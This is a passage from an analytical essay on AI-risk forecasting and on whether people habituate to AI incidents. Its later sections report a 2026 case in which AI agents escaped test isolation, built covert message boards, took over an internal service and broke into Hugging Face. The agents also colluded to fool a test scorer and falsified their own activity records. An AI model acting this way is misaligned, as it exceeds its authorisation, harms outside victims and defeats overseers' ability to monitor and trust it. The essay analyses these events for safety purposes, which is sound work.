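| Dangerous behaviour will become visible before it does serious harm | Held up | Partly |

The first two verdicts follow directly from the attack on Hugging Face. It happened during a test, and Kapoor and Narayanan say known methods of controlling agents would have prevented it.

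That explanation weakens the attack as evidence for the third verdict. If the agents got out because nobody had taken basic precautions, their success is weaker evidence of hacking skill. The two note that many security practitioners blame negligence and don't see the incidents as a new milestone in cybersecurity. The two were probably right to admit the error, but tests against well-defended targets are better evidence of the error than the break-in is.

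The fourth claim, which they call the continuity hypothesis, matters most for concern about catastrophe, because if small harms reliably come first, society will have time to respond. As evidence, they cite rogue agents whose behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did.

This supports the hypothesis, but only moderately. Suppose the chance of seeing such clumsy incidents by 2026 was 90% if harms grow gradually, and 50% if the worst systems will behave well until they are strong enough to succeed, since weaker agents could still misbehave openly. The likelihood ratio is 1.8, which would raise someone's credence in the gradual view from 50% to 64%. We also know only about the agents that people caught, and those were probably the ones that were bad at hiding. Some incidents also took a long time to become public. Agents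 tried to upload malicious software to a public repository before the July attack on Hugging Face, but the details came out only in September.

The continuity hypothesis is reassuring only if people act on the early warnings that visible harm provides. In September, Kapoor and Narayanan called society's reaction to the incidents "fierce". In October, they wrote in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the hacks had drawn only "a smattering of headlines", far fewer than the resignation of Coxon, an AI researcher who publicly predicted extinction. Both descriptions could be true if specialists reacted strongly and the public hardly noticed. But in that case, the public responded more to a frightening prediction than to visible harm.

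One of their older claims also looks weaker. *AI as Normal Technology*, their original 2025 essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem and see an urgent need for technical and policy measures. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep up, and they could reply that an urgent measure needn't be drastic. But "drastic" is too vague for anyone to tell whether the original claim was right.

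Kapoor and Narayanan now worry more about hacking, the area where the failures occurred, as we would expect if they were updating on evidence. The remaining weakness is that they defined terms such as "serious harm" so loosely that an opponent grading the same claims might reach a different result.

### From capability to catastrophe

Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do, but an estimate of catastrophe has at least two parts:

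chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose a sceptic gives 30% to the first part and 2% to the second, for an overall probability of 0.6%. A worried researcher gives 80% and 20%, for an overall probability of 16%. Progress then turns out to be fast, and the sceptic accepts the researcher's 80%. The sceptic's overall probability should rise to 1.6%, and if it stays at 0.6%, an observer should ask why. The researcher's would still be ten times as high, because the two still disagree about the second part, and no benchmark score can show whether 2% or 20% is right.

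The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, illustrates the problem. In 2021, he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander reviews it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though he helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge. Kokotajlo got most of the technology right and was too cautious in one case, as AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years before he expected. But he also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda, which didn't happen. This is only one error, but the prediction was about harm to society, as predictions of catastrophe are.

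Very low forecasts of rare events have a different problem: we can hardly score them. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100. We can score that forecast only if humanity survives, in which case it will get a Brier score of about 0.00001. A forecast of 5% would get 0.0025, which is also very close to the perfect score of 0.

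People would survive smaller disasters and could score the forecasts, but those scores would still provide information slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% to each of many unrelated disasters and another gives 1%. About 330 of these questions would have to resolve without a disaster for the evidence to favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1. The Brier score also hardly distinguishes between very low forecasts when a disaster does happen. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 would score 0.998, and a forecast of 1 in 100,000 would score 0.99998. A logarithmic score (minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened) separates them better, at 6.9 and 11.5.

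Without outcomes to correct them, these estimates can depend heavily on the format of the question. When researchers connected with the tournament asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought the experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, but nobody had tested this. A fall from 1% to 0.1% might therefore reflect a change in how the question was asked.

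### Forecasts that would help

The most useful forecasting questions can be resolved within a year or two, cover harm or safeguards as well as capability, and get different answers from people who are calm about AI risk and people who are worried about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, though it warns that nobody yet knows how well accuracy on short-run questions predicts accuracy on long-run ones.

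Such questions can settle a disagreement quickly. Suppose calm people give 10% to each of twenty fairly independent events, and worried people give 40%. If two of the events happen, the result favours the calm group by about 92 to 1. If eight happen, it favours the worried group by about 500 to 1. Some candidates, each of which would need an exact date and a named judge, are:

| Question | Reason for calm that it would test |
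|---|---|
| Will an AI agent do more than $10 million of damage to outsiders without anyone asking it to? | Harms will stay small |
| Will an outside test find that a company's monitors miss more than 5% of sabotage attempts? | Safeguards work |
| Will a serious incident come to light more than six months after it happened? | Dangerous behaviour becomes visible early |
| Will a company release a model that failed one of its own published safety thresholds? | Companies will take precautions |

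Forecasts can also test whether gains in AI capability lead to harm. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how society would be affected if AI sped up AI research by various amounts. If one of those speedups happens, researchers can grade the predictions about its effects separately from the respondents' views on whether it would happen.

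More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it would be another result about capability.

The engineer's 2025 forecast that models would stay poor at hacking was wrong, so she can no longer use it as a reason for her 8%. Her other forecast that year, about the monitors, may have been right, but she never wrote down how many missed agents "nearly every" allowed for. She could now restate it with a number and a date, but doing so can't justify the calm she has felt since 2025.

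## Does alarm return when something new and worse happens?

The engineer's forecast about hacking failed because AI agents broke into real companies. Her reaction to those break-ins is another test of her calm, since someone used to faked log files may still be shocked by a different kind of event. Psychologists know a good deal about when a faded response comes back.

### What habituation looks like in the laboratory

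Even a plant, the sensitive plant *Mimosa*, can habituate. Its leaves fold when touched, but after enough touches they reopen and stay open. In 1966, Thompson and Spencer listed nine features of habituation, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarises. *Habituation revisited* (Rankin et al., 2009) substantially changed only a few of them and added a tenth, about long-term habituation.

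The response usually shrinks along an exponential curve, like the one in the engineer's first year, and it shrinks faster when the stimulus is weak or frequent. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while. A strong new stimulus can also revive the response to the old one, an effect psychologists call dishabituation. Responses to similar stimuli weaken too, but less so the more those stimuli differ from the original.

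Each feature gives a prediction about the engineer that differs from what calibrated updating predicts:

| Feature | If she has habituated | If she is calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with repetition | She reacts less to each faked log, and her reaction fades fastest if they are mild and arrive daily | Her estimate falls only as far as each harmless ending is evidence of safety |
| Recovery after a rest | After three months' leave, the next faked log alarms her again | She keeps the estimate she left with, unless something changed while she was away |
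| Revival by a new stimulus | Any shocking event makes faked logs alarming again | She worries more about faked logs only if the event taught her something about them |
| Spread to similar stimuli | She shrugs at anything that looks like a faked log | She shrugs only at events with the same causes and safeguards |

A new and worse event should raise concern whether the earlier decline came from evidence or habituation, so the return of alarm is weak evidence by itself. How the engineer then treats the old kind of incident is more informative. If a fatal self-driving car crash leads her to start reporting faked logs to her manager again, that looks like dishabituation, because she learned nothing about language models from the crash. But if the new event was a break-in that an agent had covered up with a faked log, she has a good reason to take faked logs more seriously.

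When a habituated response has recovered and the old stimulus resumes, the response fades faster than it did the first time. Each repetition of the new stimulus also revives the old response less, according to a passage quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*. Someone who is habituating would therefore react strongly to the first AI break-in and hardly at all to the fifth, even if the fifth was just as informative. But very intense stimuli may produce no noticeable decline in response, so habituation explains calm about faked logs better than it explains calm about a disaster.

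### When habituation is good reasoning

These contrasts are less clean than the table suggests. Gershman (2024), in *Habituation as optimal filtering*, argues that habituation can be the best possible inference from the evidence. In his model, an organism estimates the intensity of whatever is stimulating it from noisy signals, and it responds according to the probability that this intensity is above a danger threshold:

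response = Φ((estimated intensity − threshold) / uncertainty)

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose the estimate stays one unit below the threshold throughout. With an uncertainty of 1, the response is 16%. After many mild signals, the uncertainty falls to 0.5 and the response to 2%. During a rest, the organism gets no signals and the world may change, so its uncertainty grows back to perhaps 0.8. The response then rises to 11%. The model reproduces both the decline and the recovery using only Bayes' rule.

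Alarm that returns after a break can therefore be reasonable. An engineer who comes back from three months' leave may be testing a new model, and she should be less sure of it than of the old one. Before treating her renewed alarm as a sign of habituation, an observer should check that the model and safeguards were the same as before her leave, and that she knew they were.

The filter is optimal only if a run of mild signals is evidence that the next ones will be mild, and if intensity changes smoothly. Those assumptions are reasonable for a *Mimosa* in the rain but much less so for AI, because companies keep replacing their models, and a system with harmful aims might cause only mild incidents while it is weak. A habituated engineer might therefore be reasoning well from assumptions that don't fit AI.

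In the same model, repeated signals above the threshold make the response grow. A reader who considers each new AI break-in serious should become more alarmed as they accumulate, until another one adds no new information.

### What people do with repeated warnings

Computer security warnings are good for studying habituation because people see so many of them. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues ran two experiments that lasted much longer than the single sessions of earlier research. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner on five consecutive days and rated the severity of warnings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They saw each of 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed, for example by turning red or jiggling.

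Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with repetition. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, by Schneier, quotes an abstract describing an earlier scanning study in which this activity dropped dramatically at the second viewing. Over the five days, the average number of times people's eyes rested on a warning fell from 9.1 to 7.35. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. Vance and colleagues also mixed in pictures that were new each day to separate habituation from tiredness.

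The second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as 102 students installed and ranked apps from an online store the researchers built. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for certain permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the rejection rate fell from 87% to 76%.

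Changing the look of the warnings prevented 21 of the 32 points of this decline, even though a warning's look is unrelated to the risk of the app behind it. So about two thirds of the decline probably had nothing to do with evidence about the risk. Some of the decline could still have been learning, since the apps were safe and nobody came to harm.

The odds that a student rejected a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after a break of a day or more, which is consistent with what habituation predicts. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are almost compatible with no recovery.

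At the end, the students rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6.03 out of 7 on average, but those who saw unchanging warnings were by then accepting nearly half of the apps they were supposed to reject. As in the near-miss studies, asking only about their beliefs would have missed the change.

People can also stay calm when a familiar message becomes more serious. In an experiment that Vance and colleagues review, people saw the same dialog box repeatedly, and when the researchers changed its contents, only 14% noticed at once. An engineer who reads every incident in the same template could overlook a break-in for the same reason. Her company could test for this by placing a made-up report of a serious incident in the usual log and counting how many people respond.

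### Weather that people stop mentioning

Habituation can also hide a slow change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between 2014 and 2016. They compared each week's temperature in each county with the local average for that week in the 1980s, and counted the posts about weather. People posted more about weather when temperatures were unusual, but the effect faded if their county had recently had similar temperatures. Weeks that were 3°C colder than the old average drew no extra comment once they had been that cold for more than five years in a row. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on the previous two to eight years, and mostly on the period two to four years before.

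People had stopped remarking on conditions that were as unpleasant as before. Moore and colleagues tested whether people had adapted to the cold by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made the mood worse after five to ten years of exposure.

This doesn't show that they had stopped caring. People comment on what surprises them, and a fifth cold winter in a row isn't surprising. Similarly, fewer posts or news stories about AI incidents wouldn't necessarily mean that people are less concerned about AI.

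A moving baseline can still prevent concern from rising when it should. If the severity of AI incidents rises by one point a year, and people compare this year's incidents with the average from two to eight years ago, the gap they notice is always five points, even after thirty years, when severity has risen by 30. Nobody has measured the baseline people use for AI, and it could be much shorter because new models arrive every few months. Moore and colleagues also caution that their result covers average temperatures, and that storms or floods may be harder to get used to. Those are probably a better comparison for a hack of a well-known company.

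### When rare problems seem common

Comparing each case with recent ones can also keep concern too high. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students a series of 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some students, who then began to call purple dots blue. In later studies, the effect persisted even when the researchers warned people about the change or paid them to be consistent. People also saw neutral faces as threatening once threatening faces became rare, and rejected more of the ethically ambiguous research proposals once clearly unethical ones became rare.

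A team of safety testers might call an incident serious if it scores above 6 out of 10, and find 20 in a year. The next year the models improve, and only 8 incidents score above 6. But the testers now call anything above 4 serious, so they report 20 again. They are as alarmed as before, although serious incidents have fallen by 60% on their old standard. A campaigner who feels that things never get better could check whether their own standard has shifted in the same way.

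Levari and colleagues also found the reverse effect. When they made blue dots more common, people became less likely to call a dot blue. AI incidents became more common in the public record during 2026, so people may have stopped counting the milder ones. To an observer this would look like habituation, but it depends on the mix of cases a person has seen, and a few severe incidents could cause it without much repetition. The laboratory shifts took place within one session, and we don't know whether they also happen to people who read incident reports over several months.

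### The reaction of summer and autumn 2026

Events in 2026 provided a rough natural test. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack by agents that turned out to be OpenAI's. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

By then, employees of AI companies had published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that the signatories included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter later had 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

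ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a call to slow down, but the letter requests only the means to do so. This matters for measuring concern, because someone can want a way to slow AI development without thinking that disaster is imminent.

The companies also paused some of their own work. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI also stopped training its latest models until it was confident of additional safeguards.

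On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of progress within the industry and between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

In 2026, concern surged among people who work on AI, but the Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos polls suggest it changed little among the public.

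### Did the reaction last?

Specialists were still debating a slowdown in December. By then Amodei had written a second essay on pacing, listing five elements he thinks any effective legislation needs. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". Amodei can therefore want more precautions without having raised his estimate of the danger. Zvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence and considers the company's best practices woefully inadequate.

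Other people had started working on the details. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and concludes that a slowdown would threaten America's lead less than many people think. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* listed METR's offer to help with pacing, a call by senators for action on AI, and OpenAI's proposal to measure pace by the improvement in its pretraining. We would expect this kind of work more from people who had changed their minds than from people who had only been frightened.

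But the costly pauses seem to have been shorter than the discussion. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that by mid-November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, and Anthropic was selling shares to the public for the first time. Protesters gathered at the company that same day. OpenAI had brought in evaluators whom Zvi calls "somewhat embedded", so the September promise had been at least partly kept. The releases don't prove that concern had faded, since the pauses may have ended because the companies had fixed the problems that led to them. Outsiders would need to see what changed in the safeguards to know whether they had.

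Zvi's coverage also had a hint of routine. He reported another rise in cyber incidents that week in a few ironic sentences, between the new models and a forecast of superintelligence, and "The Hackening" was a standing heading in both newsletters. A standing heading could be a sign of habituation, like the engineer's spreadsheet, or just a sensible way to keep track. His newsletter can't show how widely concern lasted, because a writer who covers AI every week would still be discussing it in December whatever the public felt.

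### Was it the news or the novelty?

A calibrated reaction should be proportional to how much people learned. If the reaction came from novelty or publicity, equally informative earlier or later reports should have drawn a much weaker one.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies can't control their agents. She judges the first break-in five times as likely if they can't as if they can, which raises her estimate to 56%. A similar break-in at a second company is weaker evidence because it may have the same causes, but it does show that the problem isn't confined to one firm. If she judges it three times as likely if companies can't control their agents, her estimate rises to 79%. That is a rise of 36 points and then 23, whereas the estimate of someone who responds mainly to novelty might rise 36 points and then three.

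Anthropic's disclosure in July was close to being that second break-in, and it led the company to suspend some of its own work. Later reports also got attention, including the Axios article in September about tens of thousands of incidents. That counts somewhat against the idea that only the first shock mattered, but nobody seems to have measured how much people's estimates changed after each report.

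Comparing the July attack with earlier incidents doesn't reveal habituation. Many of the incidents on METR's list came before July and drew far less notice, but the July attack was a different kind of news. It justified a larger reaction because it showed that agents would break into a real company without anyone asking them to.

The earlier incidents most similar to the Hugging Face attack were secret when they happened. Anthropic's three breaches dated back to April, but the public heard of them only after the attack, and learned the details of the agents' earlier attempts to upload malicious software only in September. People can't get used to events they haven't heard of, so the lack of alarm in the spring isn't evidence of habituation.

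Media coverage shows better signs of a novelty effect. Sydney's threats and Coxon's resignation both made good stories, but neither revealed as much about what AI agents can do as the attack on Hugging Face did.

The employees' letter doesn't mention the attack. It gives the possible automation of AI research as its reason for concern, a trend that had been visible for months. If the attack persuaded people to sign, then one kind of event revived their worry about another, as in dishabituation. The signatories could reply that both involve systems beyond human control, in which case the attack was relevant evidence. But the attack may have had little influence on them. Hugging Face had disclosed it only twelve days before Stan's report, and collecting more than a thousand signatures may have taken longer. The letter also doesn't prove that anyone's concern had risen, because the signatories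 may have been just as worried a year earlier, when nobody had asked them to sign anything.

Some signatories gave their reasons. Dawn Song cited tests showing that AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software, the sort of specific evidence a calibrated person should be able to name. Stephanie Chan wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her every few months for years, however often she updated her predictions. By the drift test, a long run of surprises in the same direction means her earlier forecasts were too slow, so her signature may reflect a correction she should have made well before July.

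Calibrated updating explains the companies' behaviour fairly well. They paused the kinds of testing and training that had gone wrong, and kept working on the problem after the first headlines. But a company worried mainly about lawsuits or its reputation might have done the same, so the evidence favours updating over a passing reaction to novelty by only perhaps two to one, which would take an observer from even odds to 67%. Public concern changed too little to need explaining.

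Researchers could still run a better test by asking the letter's signatories for their estimates now and again in mid-2027, along with any evidence that had changed their minds. If the estimates have dropped back by then, and neither the models nor their safeguards have improved, the alarm of 2026 was probably a response more to novelty than to new evidence. Recording how the signatories respond to the next break-in like the one in July would also help.

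## Would people new to the record judge the same incidents differently?

The engineer has read fifty reports of faked log files. Suppose her company gives the same reports to someone who joined last week, and he finds them far more alarming than she does. This is a fresh-eyes comparison, in which people new to a record judge the same incidents as people who have worked with it for years.

If veterans score the incident reports at 4 out of 10 for seriousness and newcomers score them at 7, the gap alone doesn't show whether the veterans are habituated or better informed. They may have grown numb and learned to overlook problems that newcomers still see. Or they may know things that newcomers don't, such as how often these incidents come to nothing, or that the company's monitor catches nearly every faked log within a minute.

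### Separating knowledge from numbness

The company could prepare forty case files, each giving the facts of one incident with names and dates removed. Every judge would score every file in a random order, because people can get used to incidents within a single session. If the same file averages 6 when it comes fifth and 5 when it comes thirty-fifth, an hour of reading has lowered its score by a point.

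Both groups then read the same briefing and score the files again. The briefing gives the facts veterans might be relying on, such as how often each kind of incident led to harm and how often each safeguard fails.

| | Before the briefing | Afterwards, if veterans knew more | Afterwards, if veterans were numb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Newcomers | 7.0 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Gap | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 |

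A gap that closes suggests that the veterans' calm came from knowledge. One that persists makes habituation more likely, but it isn't proof, since veterans may recognise patterns that nobody thought to put in the briefing. If they do, they should be good at telling serious incidents from trivial ones. Suppose later investigations find that half of the files were trivial and half were serious:

| Judges | Trivial files | Serious files | Average |
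|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Well-informed veterans | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Numb veterans | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The concern ratings of well-informed veterans and numb veterans both average 4, but the well-informed ones are nearly as worried as newcomers about the serious files. The numb ones have lost much of their ability to tell serious files from the others.

If veterans write the briefing alone, they can spoil the experiment with remarks like "We see these all the time," which encourage newcomers to stop worrying rather than inform them. The briefing should contain only checkable facts, and both a calm person and a worried one should approve it. A random subset of newcomers should read an unrelated text instead, because people may give lower scores on a second reading just from repetition.

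The pile should also include files that the veterans scored years ago, to check whether their standards have drifted. A severity record needs the same check. Suppose a veteran's score for an unchanged file has dropped from 6 to 4. If today's newcomers give it 6 even after reading the briefing, the facts in the briefing don't explain the drop, and long exposure becomes a more likely cause. If they give it 4 before reading the briefing, the change isn't limited to people with long exposure. Everyone may now know more about such incidents, or the whole field may have lowered its standard.

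The company should choose these old files at random. If it picks the ones with the highest original scores, many will score lower the second time because unusually high scores are often partly due to chance.

This comparison takes more people than many safety teams have. If judges' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the company needs about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gap.

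### When the same number means different things

When midwives in many British maternity units monitor a baby's heart rate during labour, a colleague reviews the trace at regular intervals in case the midwife at the bedside has missed a slow change. The colleague is usually just as experienced and is new only to that trace. This "fresh eyes" rule therefore protects against one person's fixed view of one case, but not against a whole profession getting used to a warning sign.

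Trained readers often disagree about the same trace, and the same reader may interpret it differently a few months later. An AI company would face the same problem, so before treating a veteran's lower score as habituation, it needs to know how much scores vary when people repeat the task.

Judges may also use the scale differently. Survey researchers address this with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented cases that everyone rates in addition to answering the real question. Since everyone rates the same cases, differences in these ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

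The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues used the method to study how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in their government. The Chinese respondents rated their own say higher, although Mexico held competitive elections and China didn't. When the researchers used the vignettes to correct for the two groups' different standards, the order reversed.

In an AI company, one vignette might describe an agent that breaks into a dummy server during a test. Suppose a veteran gives a faked log 3 and a newcomer gives it 6:

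| | Faked log | Dummy server | What the scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 3 | 3 | The two incidents are equally serious |
| Newcomer | 6 | 6 | The two incidents are equally serious |

Here they agree about how the incidents compare and differ only in what they count as a 3. If both had given the dummy server a 5, they would disagree about the faked log itself.

The correction works only if people understand the vignette in the same way and judge it by the same standard as the real case. It can also hide habituation. A veteran who has grown numb to every kind of incident will score the vignette lower too, so the correction would remove the change the company is looking for. The company should therefore also ask each judge what they would do. A veteran who writes 3 but would still stop the test has only changed how she uses the numbers, but one who would let it continue may have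 lowered her standard.

### Who leaves and who stays

Veterans can be calmer than newcomers even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose half of a company's 100 employees score a set of incidents at 8 and the other half score it at 4, for an average of 6. Over three years, 30 of the worried employees and five of the calm ones resign. The average among those who remain is 5.2, although each of them gives the same score as before.

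Hiring can widen or narrow the gap between newcomers and veterans. A company that recruits safety researchers from groups that worry about extinction will have newcomers who arrive alarmed, and one that recruits people excited about its products may have newcomers who are calmer than its veterans. In such companies, the gap reflects recruitment more than exposure to the record.

The solution is to follow individuals over time. Every new employee could score the same twenty files in their first week and again each year, mixed with new files to make the set harder to remember. The company should also send the files to people who have left. Otherwise, it would lose the scores of someone who resigned over safety, as Coxon did in 2026, just when those scores were most informative. A former employee may have a grievance, but removing names and dates helps with that too.

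### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

The closest real case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's staff judged the early signs as they appeared, outside researchers later studied the records, and security specialists commented from a distance. Nobody designed this as an experiment, so the groups differed in much more than their experience.

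In its technical report, OpenAI traced the first signs to May. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for help. Others found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

On 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of an internal software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

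A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it stopped working. This time, the responders discovered the takeover. They shut the service down, made repairs, and allowed cybersecurity tests to resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Agents had built a new message board by the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

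OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The advice of 27 June is what we would expect from staff used to agents misbehaving in tests. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a good score, as a common problem in training and evaluation. Staff who often see cheating could easily take another case for granted. But the on-call staff hadn't yet discovered the takeover, and different people knew different parts of what had happened. They may also have had no rule about when to stop a test. Any of these could explain the advice without habituation.

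It is hard to judge them fairly now, because everyone who reads about that alert knows what happened two weeks later. OpenAI could mix it with 199 other alerts from the same period, remove the dates and outcomes, and ask newcomers which runs they would stop. If they would stop 150 of the 200, including this one, they are just cautious in general. If they would stop only ten, including this one, the alert probably contained a warning that the on-call staff should have recognised.

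OpenAI also changed its account of the wider pattern. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) took the company's 28 July update to mean that the breach was isolated, because OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. A month later, the company disclosed that on 19 July agents running on another internal model had used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. It still called the attack on Hugging Face an outlier, caused by a rare combination of events.

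### Three investigators and six days

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

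Many of the agents had test tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

The researchers' view of the incident changed as they saw more of the record. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work. It then invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. The roughly 285 available on the second visit contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, after sending OpenAI two versions of their report, the researchers learned that some agents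 had falsified parts of their own activity records. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always as small tests. So even careful outsiders can miss something important if the record they see is incomplete.

The scope was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how OpenAI handled the incident. The researchers were therefore judging the agents, not OpenAI's staff, so their report can't show whether the staff had got used to the warning signs.

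OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some choices in drafting and negotiating the text. Outsiders who hope to be invited back still have some of the same incentives as insiders.

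Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, disagreed about how much these limits mattered. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another praised the researchers' work but argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI controlled access and could redact it. Others replied that OpenAI had provided more data when asked, and that the report was much better than having only the company's account. The limits weaken any conclusion about how OpenAI responded, but they leave the detailed findings about the agents largely intact.

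### Outsiders who disagreed

Many security practitioners saw ordinary negligence. In TechFinitive's *Hugging Face attack isn't an AI wake-up call*, one practitioner blamed weak isolation and excessive privileges, and said fixing them doesn't require an AI defender. Egon Rinderer, an executive at the software company NinjaOne, told Cyber Daily that good malware had already done almost everything the agents did. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness, because the test was designed to make systems break into things.

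Other outsiders found the incident far more serious. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* drew on security experts to present it as a stark warning. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton argued that people were looking for reasons to stop thinking about AI. He accepted that companies are responsible for their models, but said the attack also showed that companies don't fully control them. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

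Specialists on a single panel disagreed about how much the attack changed, according to SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*. Joshua Wright found no new methods in it and thought the agents fell well short of the best human attackers. Rich Mogull considered the swarm of agents new. Ciaran Martin said the model hadn't gone rogue, because it did what it was told, and called the incident a failure of testing and containment. Mogull had also explained the attack as the pursuit of an assigned objective in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026).

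The people closest to an incident aren't always the calmest either. OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and a critical shift in security. Rinderer called its disclosure a marketing piece, and a company might benefit from making its models sound powerful, but OpenAI was also admitting that it had lost control of them. Hugging Face was the victim, yet an employee who helped write its technical account had a milder view of the agent. He told Fortune (2026) that it "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

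Some of this disagreement arose because people had different information about the incident. Early accounts, including the one in The Decoder, described the agents as trying to steal the solutions to a test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. Someone who judged the incident in July may not have known that about 700 agents had taken part.

People also compared the attack with different things. A security practitioner who has seen hundreds of human break-ins will notice the familiar methods and the poor defences. A researcher who has spent years studying misbehaviour by AI models will notice that agents cooperated on a large scale without being asked to. Each is new to the record the other knows well, so neither is simply a newcomer. To find out whether they really disagree, somebody would need to ask them all the same questions about the same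 complete file. Separate questions should cover how skilled the attack was, how badly the safeguards failed and what the agents were willing to do, because asking only how serious it was would combine all three.

### AI systems as judges

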